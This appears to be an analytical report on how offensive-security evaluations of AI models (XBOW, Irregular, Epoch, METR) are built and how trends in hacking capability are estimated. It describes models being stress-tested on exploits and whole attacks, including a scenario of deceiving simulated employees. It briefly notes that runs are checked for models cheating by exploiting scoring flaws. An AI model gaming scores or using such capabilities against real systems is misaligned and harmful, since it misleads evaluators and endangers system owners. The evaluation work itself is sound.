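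The full system found all nine planted flaws. The researchers then removed the search patterns, the prepared inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. Without these parts, the model produced no input that triggered a flaw, so it scored zero out of nine by that standard. It pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine and named the type of flaw correctly for one of those. Reporting nine out of nine as the model's score would credit it with work that conventional software did.

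Riegler and colleagues had refined the system over five versions against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other programs. They also tried only one size of model. A frontier model might have found most of the flaws without the scaffold, which would then have contributed far less. The experiment shows that the scaffold can account for almost all of a score, but not what share it accounts for in a commercial product.

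### Luck and selection

A model's score can change between runs even when the tester changes nothing. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), who works at the security firm TrustedSec, compared six models that anyone can run on their own computers. He gave each model eight challenges on a deliberately insecure web shop. He ran each model 100 times on every challenge, 4,800 runs in all, because with only ten runs, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes.

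That difference can easily arise by chance. A model that truly succeeds 20% of the time will score 10% or lower in about 38% of ten-run tests, and 30% or higher in about 32% of them. Two companies could test this same model on the same challenge and publish scores of 10% and 30%, which would look like a threefold improvement. In 100-run tests, scores of 10% or lower and scores of 30% or higher would each occur only about 1% of the time.

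Repeating the runs doesn't remove the luck involved in choosing the challenges. McGrath's 800 runs gave a good measure of how each model did on eight challenges, but a different eight might have ranked the models differently. Many published results also come from only one run per task, which adds another source of luck. When Mythos 5 got eight times as long in *CryptanalysisBench*, it failed 12 tasks that it had solved before. The extra time is unlikely to have made it worse, and the paper attributes the reversals to the noise of single runs.

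Companies also choose which results to publish, and this inflates the published record more as more teams run tests. If the effect were the same every year, the level would be too high but the slope would be right. When five equally good teams test the same model and only the best result is published, that result will average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, assuming results follow a normal distribution. With fifty teams, it will average 2.2. The published record would rise by one standard deviation without any change in the model.

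Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, acknowledges a similar problem with the scores that AI developers report for their own models. It reduces the bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, because these sources include unflattering results too. No equivalent sources exist for discoveries in real software.

### Should the tests use stronger systems?

The equation holds the scaffold constant, but XBOW objects that the scaffold is much of what makes an attacker dangerous. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which cited tests of general-purpose AI agents on software tasks. In those tests, agents could complete work that takes a human expert about 30 minutes, and the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Ziegler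 called this "measuring the wrong thing for offensive security". XBOW's product has a coordinator that directs thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow goal. If one agent gets stuck, another starts afresh and may take a different path.

He is right that a test of a lightly equipped model can badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with it. Non-specialists can now use stronger systems too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people struggled with its harder capture-the-flag challenges even with eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an off-the-shelf coding agent. The comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, so it can't separate their effects, but it does show what an ordinary user can now do.

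Ziegler's main numerical argument is weaker. He contrasts the 30-minute tasks with XBOW's 2024 result, in which its system matched a "40-hour manual assessment". But the 40 hours come to only about 23 minutes per challenge. Ziegler himself says that the coordinator divides an assessment into small jobs that would each take a person around 30 minutes, which is very close to the figure he disputes. XBOW adds a way of running hundreds of these jobs and combining the results, which is valuable and which a test of a single agent would miss. Ziegler also describes a 48-step attack by XBOW's system, but he doesn't say how many other long attacks failed.

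How much the objection matters for a trend depends on whether stronger equipment helps all models equally. Suppose a better scaffold quadruples every model's time horizon. On a logarithmic graph, the whole line moves up by two doublings and its slope stays the same. A test with a simple scaffold would then give the right rate of progress, but the date it predicts for models reaching a dangerous level would be too late, by about 11 months at Lyptus's doubling time.

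If newer models benefit more than older ones from better test conditions, the simple test also underestimates the rate of improvement. Two findings suggest that they do. AISI says that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, and GPT-5 improved far more in XBOW's system than OpenAI's tests suggested. AISI still caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon.

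Testers could instead freeze a strong scaffold and try successive models in it, as XBOW did with GPT-5. That would answer much of Ziegler's objection and still let them compare models. But a specialised scaffold can favour certain kinds of model. De Moor and Ziegler found that the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than others in XBOW's system. One agent built on DeepSeek's R1 spent many minutes reasoning before it sent any request to the target website, and it produced an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. A trend measured in that system would have shown a setback while models were improving on other kinds of problem.

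### Irregular's agreeing signals

No single demonstration can show the rate of progress, but several kinds of evidence together might. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written in late 2025, makes this argument with four pieces of evidence. Scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. XBOW topped the HackerOne ranking. In a real campaign known as GTG-1002, a skilled group of intruders used an AI model for much of their work. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, models went from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular argued that people tend to dismiss tests as artificial and real incidents as anecdotes, but that the two together point to a genuine change.

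This is a good argument about the direction of change. Models could have memorised some of the Cybench challenges, but memorised answers wouldn't help them break into live websites. XBOW's rank depended partly on its choice of targets, but that choice couldn't affect the results on Irregular's private tasks. All four results would be very unlikely if models had not become better at hacking.

The four signals are less independent than they look, because they share some causes besides better models. Scaffolds improved everywhere, and Irregular acknowledges that its results came from different scaffolds as well as different generations of model. It attributes the recent rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and changes in the surrounding software. Adding more signals reduces the errors specific to each one, but not the errors they share.

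If *n* signals have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, together the signals are worth only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation here, but if it were 0.5, four signals would be worth 1.6 independent ones.

The signals also differ somewhat on timing. Cybench scores rose sharply in the second half of 2025, and the hard private tasks followed the same pattern, but XBOW had already reached first place on HackerOne in the second quarter. This makes it harder to say when models improved, which matters for forecasting, but it doesn't undermine the claim that they did.

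The larger difficulty is that two of the signals, the first-place ranking and the single campaign, can't show a rate of change. A ranking isn't a quantity that can double, and the campaign has no earlier value to compare it with. Only Cybench and the private tasks produced numbers at several dates, because people gave the same tasks to successive models. The ranking and the campaign make those numbers more believable as evidence about real hacking, but any estimate of speed would still have to come from the repeated tests.

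### Linking tests through shared models

Statisticians have a more precise way to combine results from different tests, provided that some models have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. The formula for the score of model *m* on test *b* is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_*b*(C_*m* − D_*b*)))

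C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula resembles one from item response theory, a branch of statistics that can compare students who have taken different exams. That theory usually uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used whole-test scores because many testers publish nothing more detailed.

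The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is 1 and a model's capability starts four units below the difficulty of the test, then rises by one unit every three months. Its scores at three-month intervals will be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The score rises slowly at first and then steeply, although the underlying progress is steady. The leap on Irregular's hard tasks could reflect faster progress or the steep part of such a curve.

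As an example of linking, suppose an early model scores 50% on Test 1 and a late model scores 50% on Test 2. Again, α is 1 for both tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | Not tested |
| Late model | Not tested | 50% |
| Shared model | 73% | 27% |

Without the shared model, we know only that the early model's capability equals the difficulty of Test 1 and the late model's equals the difficulty of Test 2. The late model could be far better, slightly better or even worse, depending on how the difficulty of the two tests compares. A hundred more models would not help us compare the early and late models if each took only one of the two tests and we knew nothing else about the added models.

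The shared model scored 73% on Test 1 and 27% on Test 2, so its capability is one unit above the difficulty of Test 1 and one unit below that of Test 2. Test 2 is therefore two units harder than Test 1, and the late model is two units more capable than the early one. The formula predicts that the late model would score 88% on Test 1, which it has never taken.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that how many models fail a test depends on how capable those models are. A test that only weak models have taken will have a high failure rate even if it is fairly easy, so the failure rate alone is not enough to judge difficulty. Accurate estimates require testing models with a wide range of abilities.

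The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one test's difficulty at zero and its α at 1. They also left out any model with results on three or fewer tests, to ensure enough overlap. Even then, their 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and test.

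The formula has no terms for the scaffold or the budget. This need not do much harm if every model takes a given test under the same conditions. If every model had two million tokens on Test 1 and ten million on Test 2, Test 2 would appear somewhat easier than it would with two million, but the models could still be compared.

The comparison fails when conditions vary within a test. Suppose the late model had extra tokens on Test 2, which raised its measured capability by one unit. With the same token budget as the shared model, it would have scored 27%, so its true lead over the early model is one unit instead of two. Ho and colleagues say that many of the scores they took from outside sources were produced using different scaffolds for different models on the same test, so their results probably contain some of this error.

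Linking can produce a rate of progress. In Epoch AI's continuously updated index, which is based on the method, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Detecting a change in that rate is harder. When Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never accelerated, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

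Most of the commercial demonstrations can't be used in such a calculation because a leaderboard place or a count of flaws in SQLite or Chrome is not a score out of a known total. XBOW's 104 public challenges come closest, but different tools were scored under different conditions, and linking can't correct for that.

### Epoch's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* applied the method to hacking. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This means the trend would have predicted Mythos Preview's score for a model released about seven months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of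 1 to 5 months.

Newer and harder tests, which few models had come close to completing, revealed a gap between the two models' hacking abilities. Epoch AI found two reasons why some observers had thought the models were about equally good. Some testers had tried only an early version of Mythos Preview, not the much stronger one that Anthropic released to selected partners in April. Models also already scored near the maximum on several of the tests.

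The index includes data from commercial companies, such as XBOW's private test of web attacks and a test by Irregular in which models must complete whole attacks. It also includes AISI's challenges and ranges, and tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own models. A security company's results can therefore contribute to a trend if the company has tested several models on the same tasks. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores reported by different AI developers were comparable, but it couldn't confirm any further details of XBOW's test.

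Epoch AI also had to decide when a changed test should count as a new one. OpenAI had used one set-up for its capture-the-flag challenges up to o3 and a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onwards. Epoch AI treated the results as two separate tests, so that a change in the set-up wouldn't look like a change in the models. Other decisions rested on judgement. The creators of ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, estimated that only 60% to 70% could be exploited in the way the test demanded. Epoch AI therefore rescaled the scores to treat 65% as the maximum, and reported that any maximum of 50% or more would give similar results.

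The index is better for spotting an unusual model than for measuring how fast hacking ability improves over the long term. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes a version with 34 added cyber tests, warns that the method stretches each subject's scores so that they rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models were improving at hacking twice as fast as at everything else, the long-term slope wouldn't show it. A lead measured in months is more robust, because stretching the scale enlarges the lead and the yearly gain in the same proportion, but the index still can't establish the speed of the trend itself.

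Epoch AI lacked a suitable test of how well models find vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting them, that models had not already saturated, so it looked at the flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, reported that Mythos Preview had found just one minor flaw in it, after other AI tools had examined the code. As with Google's Chrome fixes, the count doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of greater spending, and Epoch gave no figure for how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

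## Have security companies built repeatable tests of their own?

Epoch AI could include results from XBOW and Irregular in its index because both companies had given the same tasks to more than one model. Their private tests are the strongest evidence that companies produce more than single demonstrations. Security companies also build tests that others repeat. In a testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

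### Freezing a vulnerable application

*Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test that XBOW built from open-source applications in which it once found a real vulnerability. XBOW keeps each application at the version that had the flaw, so each new model gets the same test even after developers fix the flaw in later versions. Because XBOW knows that the flaw is there, it can work out a miss rate, which it couldn't do for live sites on HackerOne.

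According to *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), the model works inside XBOW's agent and has 80 actions to succeed. Each action is a script or a set of commands, and it can call on XBOW's own attack tools. XBOW counts a success only if the agent produces a validated exploit for the vulnerability, so pointing to a suspicious line of code isn't enough. The 80-action limit dates from 2025 or earlier. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* explains that agents sometimes succeeded after more actions, but that starting a fresh agent, without the false assumptions the old one had built up, was more efficient.

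The miss rate covers only flaws that XBOW had already found. Suppose an application has 20 flaws and XBOW's earlier agents found eight. A new model that finds seven of those eight has a miss rate of 12.5%, even if it misses all the other twelve. Finding any of those twelve would not lower its miss rate. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what share of all flaws a model would find.

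Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of some of the flaws, because people who find flaws in open-source software usually publish the details after the developers have fixed them. Ziegler doesn't mention any check for this. De Moor and Ziegler acknowledged that the program that validates one common type of web attack sometimes wrongly accepted GPT-5's results, and that XBOW's staff keep improving the validators. If the validators became stricter between two models' tests, the later model would have faced a harder test.

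### Better models or a mixture of models?

XBOW's success rate on what it called fixed benchmarks rose from 25% to 40% in the spring of 2025, and then to 55%. XBOW had largely outgrown its original challenges and collected harder ones from open-source projects. For each task, the company told the agent which part of the application to attack and what type of flaw to look for.

XBOW credited the rise to a technique it called an alloy. An agent normally calls the same model for every action. In an alloy, the software picks one of two models at random for each action and gives it the whole conversation so far, with the other model's contributions presented as its own. The agent makes no more calls than before, but an attack that needs several good ideas can draw on the strengths of both models.

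To measure the effect, XBOW gave each task to two agents and counted it as solved if either succeeded.

| The two agents | Tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| Both using the alloy | 68.8% |
| Both using Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| One using Sonnet 4.0, the other Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Both using Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |

One agent on each model did no better than two on Sonnet, so the gain came from mixing the models within a single attempt. Mixing two models from the same company gave only the average of their separate results, apparently because the models were too similar.

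The alloy can't explain the whole rise from 25% to 55%, because the models improved at the same time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared in March, was clearly better than Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.0 was better still. We can roughly estimate how much of the rise came from mixing models by using the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. In the paired runs, mixing multiplied the odds by about 1.6 compared with Sonnet alone, while the whole rise multiplied them by about 3.7. If mixing helps single runs as much as paired ones, it accounts for a little over a third of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

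In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced the alloy and raised the success rate from 55% to 79%. GPT-5's lead over any single earlier model was larger than this, because the 55% already included the benefit of mixing models. By the same rough estimate, Sonnet alone would have scored about 43%. De Moor and Ziegler also published a chart of the agent's success rate with different models over time, and called the trend a steep upward trajectory. The chart also has the form of a trajectory as this report uses the term, but they didn't say whether they had rerun the older models in the latest agent. If they plotted each model's score from the time of its release, the slope also reflects the improvements XBOW had made to its own software.

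### Did XBOW keep the test the same?

In April, Ziegler (2026) published new figures in *GPT-5.5*. GPT-5 had missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%.

Ziegler's figure for GPT-5 doesn't match the one from the previous August. The August success rate of 79% means a miss rate of 21%, about half of what Ziegler reported eight months later. GPT-5 is unlikely to have become so much worse, so XBOW probably changed the tasks, the scaffold or the scoring.

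Harder tasks are a plausible explanation, because XBOW had already replaced one set that had become too easy. It may also have stopped telling the agent where to look and what to look for. Ziegler describes the 2026 test as covering the full process of identifying and exploiting a flaw, which sounds like a bigger job than the one XBOW described in 2025. It's unclear whether the three miss rates cover only black-box tests or white-box tests as well.

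A week before publishing these figures, Ziegler wrote that XBOW runs "the same set of applications against every model we've ever considered". This could still be true if XBOW reruns old models whenever it renews the set. In that case, the three April figures come from the same tasks and are comparable with one another in that respect, but not with the 25%, 40%, 55% and 79% from 2025. It is less certain that all three models had the same scaffold. If the 40% comes from an older version of XBOW's agent, some of the improvement since then is due to XBOW's programmers.

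### Three points and a doubling time

A fall in the miss rate from 18% to 10% nearly halves the number of flaws the tester misses, although the change is only eight percentage points. Ziegler recommends measuring the "odds for discovery", the hit rate divided by the miss rate, which makes such improvements easier to see.

| Model | Released | Miss rate | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 40% | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
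| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18% | 82 ÷ 18 = 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10% | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 |

The odds rose sixfold in about eight and a half months, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Odds are a sensible scale here because, in the formula Ho and colleagues used to link tests, the logarithm of the odds equals α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty. If capability rises steadily and difficulty stays fixed, the odds double at regular intervals.

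The length of those intervals depends on α, the steepness of the test, as well as on the models. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the odds rise faster than on a test with a wide spread of difficulty. XBOW's 3.3 months therefore can't be compared with Lyptus's 5.7 months, which is a doubling time for the length of tasks.

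The estimate is also too uncertain to support a forecast. XBOW didn't publish the number of tasks or runs. If there were 100 tasks and each model attempted each one once, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time would be roughly 2.3 to 5.7 months from chance alone. A doubling time of 2.3 months would bring the miss rate from 10% in April 2026 to 0.3% a year later, which is too low to measure with 100 tasks. A doubling time of 5.7 months would bring it to 2.5%.

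The scaffold adds to the uncertainty. If XBOW's improvements to it doubled the odds between August and April, the models contributed a factor of three instead of six, and their doubling time was 5.4 months.

The table's three points show convincingly that the later models did much better on XBOW's tasks, but they give little indication of whether the pace is steady. The odds doubled every 3.7 months up to Opus 4.6 and every 2.6 months after that, but the two rates would be the same if GPT-5.5 had missed 12% instead of 10%.

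XBOW's white-box test, by contrast, is too easy. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler called the test "dead", though he didn't give the score. XBOW could build a new test from harder flaws, but to continue the trend it would also have to run some of the older models on it.

### Eighty actions or a million tokens

When XBOW first tested Opus 4.7, it seemed worse than earlier models because it found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities within the fixed number of actions. Ziegler and his colleagues then noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to try one thing at a time, while Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once.

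If one model makes five attempts in each script and another makes one, 80 actions give the first model 400 attempts and the second 80, although the second may have used far fewer tokens. When XBOW compared the models by tokens, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6. XBOW also tried telling Opus 4.7 that actions were limited and that ambitious ones were often preferable.

Counting actions may have raised GPT-5's score for the same reason. De Moor and Ziegler noticed that the model could write unusually long and correct sequences of commands in a single step. This is a real skill, but a limit of 80 actions rewards it more than a limit on tokens would, so the choice of limit may explain some of the jump from 55% to 79%.

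Changing the measure was reasonable, but XBOW changed it after seeing a result that looked wrong. A company that examines its method only when a new model disappoints will tend to correct only the errors that make progress look slow. Testers can guard against this by choosing the budget in advance or by publishing results for several budgets every time. In May, XBOW published something like this range of results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although it left Opus 4.7 out of the chart based on actions.

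With 80 actions, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. When both had the source code, it missed 55% fewer. If the earlier figure of 18% for Opus 4.6 applies to the same black-box test, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, which would put it level with GPT-5.5. It was the best model XBOW had tested when compared by output tokens, but not by estimated cost, because Anthropic had said it would charge five times as much for it as for an Opus model. For the same money, XBOW often got better results by letting GPT-5.5 work for longer.

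A forecaster could therefore get different trends from the same tests depending on whether the models had equal actions, tokens or money. Comparing models at equal cost is probably most useful for predicting how many people will be able to afford an attack, while comparing them at equal tokens is more informative about the models themselves.

XBOW may also have had only the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI described. Anthropic invited XBOW to test the model about two months before Ziegler published his results on 12 May.

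XBOW has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent it uses for the tests. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, used the miss rates to advertise a new version. Ziegler also found that taking away access to the running website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, and he called access to the live site XBOW's "value proposition". But XBOW also publishes unflattering results. In a test of whether models could tell if a script was safe to run on a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, behind Opus 4.6 at 81.2%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose instructions XBOW had tuned, scored 90.1%.

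### Irregular's private tasks

AI developers hire Irregular, which doesn't sell a hacking agent, to test their models. Its longest published series of results comes from a set called Atomic Tasks. Each task tests one basic skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out how an undocumented network protocol works. Irregular keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

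Irregular sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard groups, and keeps the tasks in each group the same. Models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks over the 18 months to late 2025. Their scores on the hard tasks, which can require chaining several vulnerabilities together, jumped from near zero to about 60% in the second half of 2025.

Irregular kept the tasks fixed but warns that it did not do the same for the scaffolds. Each point is also an average over the most capable models available at the time, so it can change with the choice of models. If three models score 60%, 30% and 0%, their average is 30%. If the tester drops the weakest from the next round, the average rises to 45% without any model having improved. Reporting the best model's score at each date, with a list of all the models tested, would avoid this.

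The series is still much better evidence of a trend than a list of discoveries is. Scaffolds and averaging alone are unlikely to have raised results on the hard tasks from near zero to 60% in a few months. But how much they contributed is unknown, so the size of the jump doesn't show how fast the models themselves improved.

In 2026, Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 such tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results by skill instead of difficulty, so they don't extend the 2025 series.

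| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Two of the three categories are saturated, and an overall average would have hidden the lack of progress on the third. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once.

Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a harder test for whole attacks. Irregular says its designers study real intrusions, map out the attackers' choices and build new environments in which a model faces similar choices. A model may have to extract a password from a recording of a meeting, or deceive simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are. The environments include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, which the ranges AISI used for Mythos Preview lacked. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation,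 and that it hasn't fully explored how the settings used to run a model affect its score.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of its attempts on average and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The gap is large, but ten scenarios are a small sample, and another ten might have produced very different percentages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) summarises Irregular's test of Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. Beam averaged between 43% and 60% across categories of single tasks but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. A model that can solve separate tasks evidently can't always combine them, so a trend in one ability doesn't establish a trend in the other.

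### Real products in a frozen test

XBOW's applications and Irregular's single tasks both contain flaws that the testers know about. With FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to measure how well models find unknown flaws, and to avoid the problems that make counts of bugs in Chrome or SQLite hard to compare. Models search current, real products, including databases, browsers and physical phones, with no planted flaws and no directions on where to look.

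Irregular specifies the product and its settings, the goal, and the model's starting position, tools and budget for each test. One goal is to get a file out of a phone's download folder, starting from an app with no special permissions. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. Irregular also sets traps to detect partial progress, such as installing an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if a model working through the browser mentions the name, it has probably found a leak.

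The Astra test used 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The difference is far too large to be due to luck in the individual runs.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels worked less well. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Nobody knows in advance which flaws a product contains, so Irregular has to predict difficulty from factors such as the product's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it. It acknowledges that these predictions are uncertain and later checks them against the models' results.

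The Elite result is also hard to interpret because Irregular didn't publish the number of challenges at each level. If the percentages refer to the same 34 challenges that Sol solved, at most about 30 of the 226 were Elite. Zero successes out of 30 would indicate a meaningful limit on Astra's ability, but five challenges would be too few to show one.

Freezing the set partly solves the problem of changing targets. If one model finds a flaw in a database and the vendor fixes it, Irregular still tests the next model on the flawed version, so the count doesn't fall just because the first model did well. But once the vendor announces the fix, a later model may learn about the flaw from its training data, and its result would then partly reflect memory rather than the ability to find flaws.

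Irregular therefore says that results are comparable only if the models face the same version of the set at the same time, and that testers should report the date. By this rule, a test of one model in June can't be compared with a test of another in September, even on identical software. Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same version but didn't give the dates of the runs. If it reused Sol's results from an earlier test, the comparison would break Irregular's rule.

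When Irregular renews the set, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If Astra's successor scores 38% on the next version, as Astra did on this one, it could be no better than Astra, or it could be much better but taking a harder test. The next version may well be harder, because Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Irregular is reporting to the vendors, who will presumably fix them.

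The shared-model method from the previous section could solve this problem. If Irregular also runs Astra on the new version and it scores 25%, the successor has made progress. If Astra scores 38% again, the successor hasn't. Repeating this at every renewal would eventually produce a trend. Each comparison would add its own error, however, and the series would break if a developer withdrew an old model before Irregular could test it again. The one published comparison, between Sol and Astra, shows a large difference between two models but not whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

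### What the companies disclose

Irregular's clients could influence what becomes public. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the Astra test and thanked it for its commitment to testing. Readers know about the Beam test through Reflection's own summary. There's no sign that either client distorted the results. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. That finding isn't obviously convenient for OpenAI, although a reputation for capability can help sell a model.

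Outsiders also can't check or extend the companies' results. XBOW and Irregular have good reasons for keeping tasks private, but they could publish the number of runs, the budgets and the margins of error without revealing any answers. XBOW did share the data from its 2025 experiment with mixed models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the company's SOLVE difficulty scores from single vulnerabilities to whole operations. Neither company has published how long human experts take on these tasks, which would make the scores meaningful outside the particular test.

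| | XBOW's frozen applications | Atomic Tasks | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Real flaws in open-source applications; number not given; set renewed at least once | Private; fixed within each level in 2025; 22 tasks in 2026 | Private; ten scenarios in 2026 | 226 challenges on real products; some described |
| Scaffold | XBOW's own agent, described in outline; unclear whether constant | Changed during the 2025 series | Not described | Same tools for each model on a given challenge; details not given |
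| Budget | 80 actions; some comparisons by tokens or cost | Not given | Not given | Fixed for each challenge; amount not given |
| Number of runs | Pairs of runs in the 2025 experiment; not given for 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Human times | None | None; difficulty scores instead | None | None; predicted difficulty instead |
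| Client's role | AI developers gave early access to some models; XBOW sells the agent | None stated for 2025; OpenAI worked with Irregular in 2026 | OpenAI worked with Irregular; Reflection published its own summary | OpenAI worked with Irregular |

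## How do evaluators turn a fixed set of tasks into a trend?

XBOW and Irregular gave the same tasks to successive models, but their scores mean little outside their own tests. The rise from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench shows that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, but not how large a job it can now handle. METR addressed this problem by measuring models in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the method on software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and other researchers have since applied it to hacking.

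The method works because models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models at the time solved almost every task that takes people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. METR attributes this more to trouble with long sequences of actions than to a lack of the skills each step needs.

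### Timing people and running models

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks that take humans between a second and 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. They included the very short tasks for the oldest models, because a model that fails every task has no measurable time horizon.

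The researchers timed professionals, who had an average of about five years' experience, on most of the tasks. They then rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks, for which they used estimates. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one.

Leaving out the failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on tasks of a minute or more succeeded. For example, if two of four professionals finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long.

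The choice of people to time matters even more. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a capable newcomer two hours. Someone who already knew the system might finish it in minutes.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers classed every run as a success or a failure. METR has since changed some details. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new models, describes six runs per task. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

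### From success rates to a time horizon

For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Ho and colleagues used to link tests, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. A statistical program finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

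With natural logarithms, the formula is simpler when written as the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose the program estimates an *h* of 60 minutes and a β of 1 for an invented model. The model's odds of success on a task are then 60 divided by the task's length in minutes.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 80% |
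| 30 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20), so the 80% horizon is the task length at which 60 ÷ *t* = 4, or 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/β). A less reliable model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.8 would have an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

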